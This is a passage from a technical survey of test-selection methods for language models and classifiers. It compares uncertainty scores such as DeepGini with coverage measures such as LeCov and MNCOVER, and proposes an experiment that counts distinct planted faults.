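Uncertainty scores take little computation. On the handwritten digits, ranking a test set took one or two seconds with DeepGini and between 11 and 53 seconds with coverage. The scores need one run per test and the probabilities of all labels, but no access to the model's neurons or training data, both of which bin-based coverage needs.

The main obstacle to using the formula with large language models is that it needs a fixed set of labels. When a model answers in its own words, applying the formula to the next token would give a question a high score even if the model's probability were split only between two phrasings of the same answer.

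### Coverage for models that write text

Shao's (2024) University of Waterloo master's thesis, *Towards Effectively Testing Sequence-to-Sequence models from White-Box Perspectives*, comes closest to using token importance to test large language models. It uses either gradients or the alignment between input and output words to find tokens that are likely to cause an error when changed. The model tested is a Transformer for translation and question answering. In translation, both methods found more bugs than existing automatic testing methods with the same number of tests. In ranking question-answering tests, word alignment performed about as well as the baselines, and the gradient method did better. Shao uses token importance to choose where to change a text, whereas MNCOVER uses masks to choose which internal activity to count.

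Importance-based coverage is older than MNCOVER. *Importance-Driven Deep Learning System Testing* (Gerasimou, Eniser and colleagues, 2020) measures how varied a test set is using the parts of a network that matter most. Ren and colleagues left this measure out of their study, so their comparison includes no importance-based coverage. They excluded it because it requires tracing relevance backwards through the layers, which they consider impractical for testing and unsuited to generative models.

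#### LeCov

*LeCov* (Xie, Song and colleagues, 2024) defines nine coverage measures for models that generate text. Four summarise each attention head's output as a single number (its mean, variance, skewness or kurtosis) and count the bins these numbers fall into. Three count active neurons, for example those active more than a set number of times during an answer. The last two count the bins that the model's uncertainty values fall into. Unlike MNCOVER, none of these measures tracks which word attends to which.

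Xie and colleagues ranked tests by each test's own coverage and selected the top 5%, 10% or 15%. They compared the result with random selection, DeepGini, the top score and the gap score. Their measure of success is an average error, where lower is better. They do not define it in detail, but it is probably the distance between a certain failure and a judge model's verdict on the answer. For Vicuna, a model based on Llama, the averages on two sets of factual questions were:

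| Selection | TriviaQA | NQ-Open |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.51 | 0.56 |
| DeepGini | 0.57 | 0.54 |
| Coverage: frequently active neurons | 0.44 | 0.48 |
| Coverage: skewness of attention outputs | 0.53 | 0.56 |
| Coverage: likelihood bins | 0.44 | 0.67 |

Counting frequently active neurons beat both random selection and DeepGini on these questions. Likelihood bins tied for best on one set and were much worse than chance on the other. Skewness did no better than chance with Vicuna but reached 0.52 on NQ-Open with Llama 2, compared with about 0.56 for DeepGini. With nine measures, one will often look good by luck, and a tester would need labelled failures to find out which.

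DeepGini lost most of the advantage it had on classifiers, possibly because of the phrasing problem described above. Xie and colleagues do not explain how they applied DeepGini to whole answers.

The good result for frequently active neurons may partly reflect the length of the answers, because a longer answer gives each neuron more chances to exceed the required number of activations. If Vicuna's longer answers contain more errors, selecting tests by answer length could work just as well. The comparison does not include answer length as a baseline.

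Xie and colleagues also found more failures when they used coverage to guide how new tests were generated. On NQ-Open with Llama 2, their best measure reached a success rate of 86, compared with 60 when the search kept variants at random and 70 for the better of two genetic searches. The random baseline is fairer than the one Ren and colleagues used, because it also alters some variants repeatedly. But the changes include deleting words and swapping them at random. Ren and colleagues avoid swaps because they can turn "I saw a man with a telescope" into "I saw a telescope with a man". Some of the failures may therefore be reasonable answers to questions that no longer make sense. Both studies also report that coverage-guided search can make models produce more undesirable outputs.

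#### Translation and summaries

Ren and colleagues extended their coverage-guided search to translation and summarisation. They measured how far the altered inputs lowered BLEU, a score for the overlap between a model's text and a reference text. Random changes lowered it by 7.11%, and changes guided by the three coverage measures combined lowered it by 10.65%. The guided search took about 7,700 seconds, compared with 265 for classifiers, because the translation and summarisation models were larger and produced longer outputs.

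To reduce this work, they suggest measuring coverage on only some tokens or layers, but the number of possible selections grows exponentially. A learned mask is one way to search through them. The potential reduction is large, because a 1,000-token prompt in a model with 1,024 attention heads has about 512 million attention weights from a token to itself or an earlier one. But a pair mask like that of Sekhon and colleagues would need about 16 billion gates for a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens, so masks for large models would probably have to use predicted gates or cover whole heads or layers.

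### A comparison that would isolate the masks

Adding masks to coverage barely changed average failure rates on BERT and RoBERTa. A better experiment would count distinct faults, since many failing tests can have the same cause.

Suppose a pool of 100 tests contains 28 failing ones. One fault causes 20 of the failures, a second causes five, a third causes two and a fourth causes one. A tester can afford to check ten tests:

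| Selection | Failing tests | Distinct faults |
|---|---|---|
| Ten failures with the same cause | 10 | 1 |
| Random, on average | 2.8 | 1.6 |
| One failure from each fault and six passing tests | 4 | 4 |

The first selection has the highest failure rate of the three, but it finds fewer faults than random selection. An uncertainty ranking could produce such a selection if the model is unsure about every sentence from one template. Coverage might avoid this by dropping sentences that trigger the same activity, and masks could help by ignoring differences in irrelevant words.

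To count distinct faults, an experimenter has to know which failures belong together. One solution is to plant faults by fine-tuning the model on wrong labels for certain patterns, such as one kind of negation or a particular group of names. After confirming that the model has learned each fault, the experimenter would

1. learn the masks on the faulty model, using texts that are not in the pool of tests, and fix a cut-off for open gates in advance
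2. set several budgets, such as 10, 50 and 200 tests, so that no method can benefit from a favourable threshold
3. let each method select exactly that number of tests from the same pool
4. count the distinct faults among the selected tests, and repeat the experiment with many pools, test orders and random seeds.

The methods compared should include masked coverage, unmasked coverage, an uncertainty score and random selection. They should also include coverage with a random mask that has as many open word and pair gates as the learned mask. If the random mask did as well as the learned one, the benefit would come from counting fewer neurons, not from choosing the important ones. For generative models, selecting by answer length and by differences between the texts would test simpler explanations for any gain.

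Planted faults may be easier to find than natural ones, because they depend on patterns that the experimenter chose. A second round could use natural failures and group them by cause. For example, two failures could count as one fault if the same small correction to the training data repairs both. This takes much more work, and people may disagree about the groups, so the experimenter should group the failures before seeing which method selected them.

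The comparison should also record the computation and human work needed to find each distinct fault, including what is needed to learn the mask. LeCov's measures need the model's complete answer, so they can only save the work of checking it. Measuring coverage on the prompt alone takes one forward pass, and a tester could use the result to decide whether to generate an answer. Where a program can check short answers, running every test may take fewer resources than any of these methods.
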